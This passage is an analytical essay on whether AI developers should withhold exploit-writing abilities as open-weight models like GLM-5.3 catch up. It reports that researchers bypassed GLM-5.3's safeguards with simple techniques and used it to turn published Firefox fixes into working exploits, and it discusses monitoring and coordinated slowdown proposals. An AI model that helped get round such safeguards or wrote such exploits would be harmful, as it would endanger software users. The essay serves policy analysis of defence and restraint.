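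OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August shows that a leading company will sometimes make the larger sacrifice alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said only days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The decision also had some benefit for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last, and OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of its first warning.

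### How far behind the rivals are

The rival with the weakest safeguards matters most for *a*. If OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that can write exploits and both block most attackers, neither model makes the other company's filter pointless. An open-weight model of equal skill could make both filters pointless, because people can remove its safeguards.

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for the best open models of mid-2026, down from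 six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute found that how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the kind of task. The earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months before on short tests of single skills, but on a simulated attack against a whole company network it matched only those from almost seven months before. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

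A six-month lag is large when abilities grow quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about the same period, so the best closed models can do tasks about twice as long as the best open ones can.

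The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview shows how competitors catch up to a given level of skill. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's results. GLM-5.3 completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on those tasks. Uren was therefore too early in June, at least about exploits, but largely right by the end of August.

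Newer closed models were still ahead at exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But GLM-5.3 completed only 130 exploit tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. So a rival model that can find flaws doesn't necessarily give attackers an equally good source of exploits.

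Z.ai also briefly tried restraint. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights within weeks. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers found the safeguards no harder to bypass.

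Those Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update, so attackers can study the correction to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For about $1,000 in computing per version, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

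The attack cost more than that figure suggests, since the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and never succeeded. By October, *a* was probably high for some attacks on Firefox and lower for attacks on Chrome, even though both involve the same skill. A developer that uses one value of *a* for all exploit writing may lift a useful restriction because a rival can break an easier target.

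An open model's ability to cause harm also doesn't show how much harm people will do with it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is a fair reason to doubt the highest estimates of *H*, but weaker evidence that the model is harmless, since attackers rarely announce which tools they use and a month is a short time.

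### A restriction that expires

Suppose that when a developer first withholds exploit writing, 20% of the harm from it would happen anyway. As open models catch up, this share rises by 10 percentage points a month until it levels off at 90%. As before, *H* is 65, the restriction stops 90% of the avoidable harm, and users lose 10 units of direct benefit. The last column adds the 9.6 units of collateral loss from the earlier example of a broad filter with a fallback. All amounts are yearly rates.

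| Months since release | Harm that would happen anyway | Harm prevented | Net gain, precise restriction | Net gain, broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 46.8 | 36.8 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 35.1 | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 23.4 | 13.4 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 80% | 11.7 | 1.7 | −7.9 |
| 7 and later | 90% | 5.9 | −4.2 | −13.8 |

The precise restriction stops being worthwhile after a little more than six months, and the broad filter after less than five. Lifting the precise restriction late matters little, because the developer could keep it for another two years before losing everything it had gained. With the broad filter, the whole gain is gone within the first year. A developer that has to start with a broad filter should therefore plan from the beginning to narrow it.

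The six months apply to one level of skill. When the developer releases a stronger model, open models can't yet match its added skill, so *a* starts low again for that skill. The developer can lift the block on exploits that open models already write and keep it on those that only the newest models can write. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 made a similar distinction for finding vulnerabilities.

The repairs defenders make while a restriction lasts may be worth more than the restriction itself. In the example, before the precise restriction expires, it prevents about 10 more units of harm than it gives up in benefit. After that, rivals' models make 58.5 units of harm a year possible (90% of 65). If defenders have used the delay to make attacks a third less damaging, they prevent 19.5 of those units every year. Defenders would have made some of these repairs without a delay, but attackers would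 have had the same tools in the meantime.

This benefit depends on fixes reaching users quickly. The maintainers' growing backlog after Project Glasswing suggests that many won't, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help attackers until users install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 took between 12 hours and two days to produce an exploit.

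### Attempts to slow down together

If developers restrained themselves together, *a* would stay low for longer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

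The letter's signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow AI research if necessary, but they don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their proposal concerns the growth of AI in general, not a particular skill such as exploit writing, and the letter doesn't specify who would check that everyone had slowed down.

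In November, OpenAI's leaders made more specific proposals. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of how capable their models are. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

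The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training and measures their loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, assuming the usual natural logarithm. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not go past a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

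Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' figures aren't comparable, because each company measures the loss on its own code. A company could presumably make its models look weaker by choosing code that is harder to predict. Companies also measure the loss before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason and act. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

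Exploit writing illustrates the problem. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking skills developed in the later stages of training, where a limit on perplexity would not have caught them. A limit strict enough to hold back hacking would also hold back everything else, including medicine and mathematics. That might be justified if the danger comes from general intelligence, which people could lose control of, but it is a poor way to withhold one risky skill that most users would hardly miss.

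Altman and Brockman do not name an outside body to check the companies' figures. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could check whether a company measured its loss honestly and, more usefully, test for particular dangerous skills.

The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump, has gone further towards outside checks. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. These steps don't limit general capability or any single skill. They could help developers trust each other's promises, although an auditor that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it.

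An agreement on specific skills would be easier to check than one on perplexity. For example, developers could agree to stop their public models from writing exploits until most users of the affected software had installed the patches. Outsiders could test this by trying to get exploits from each public model, without seeing any company's private code or training runs. Each company would also give up less than under a general limit, so it would have less reason to cheat. But the six companies that agreed to hire auditors don't include Z.ai, and one open-weight release from a developer outside the agreement could undo most of the agreement's benefit.
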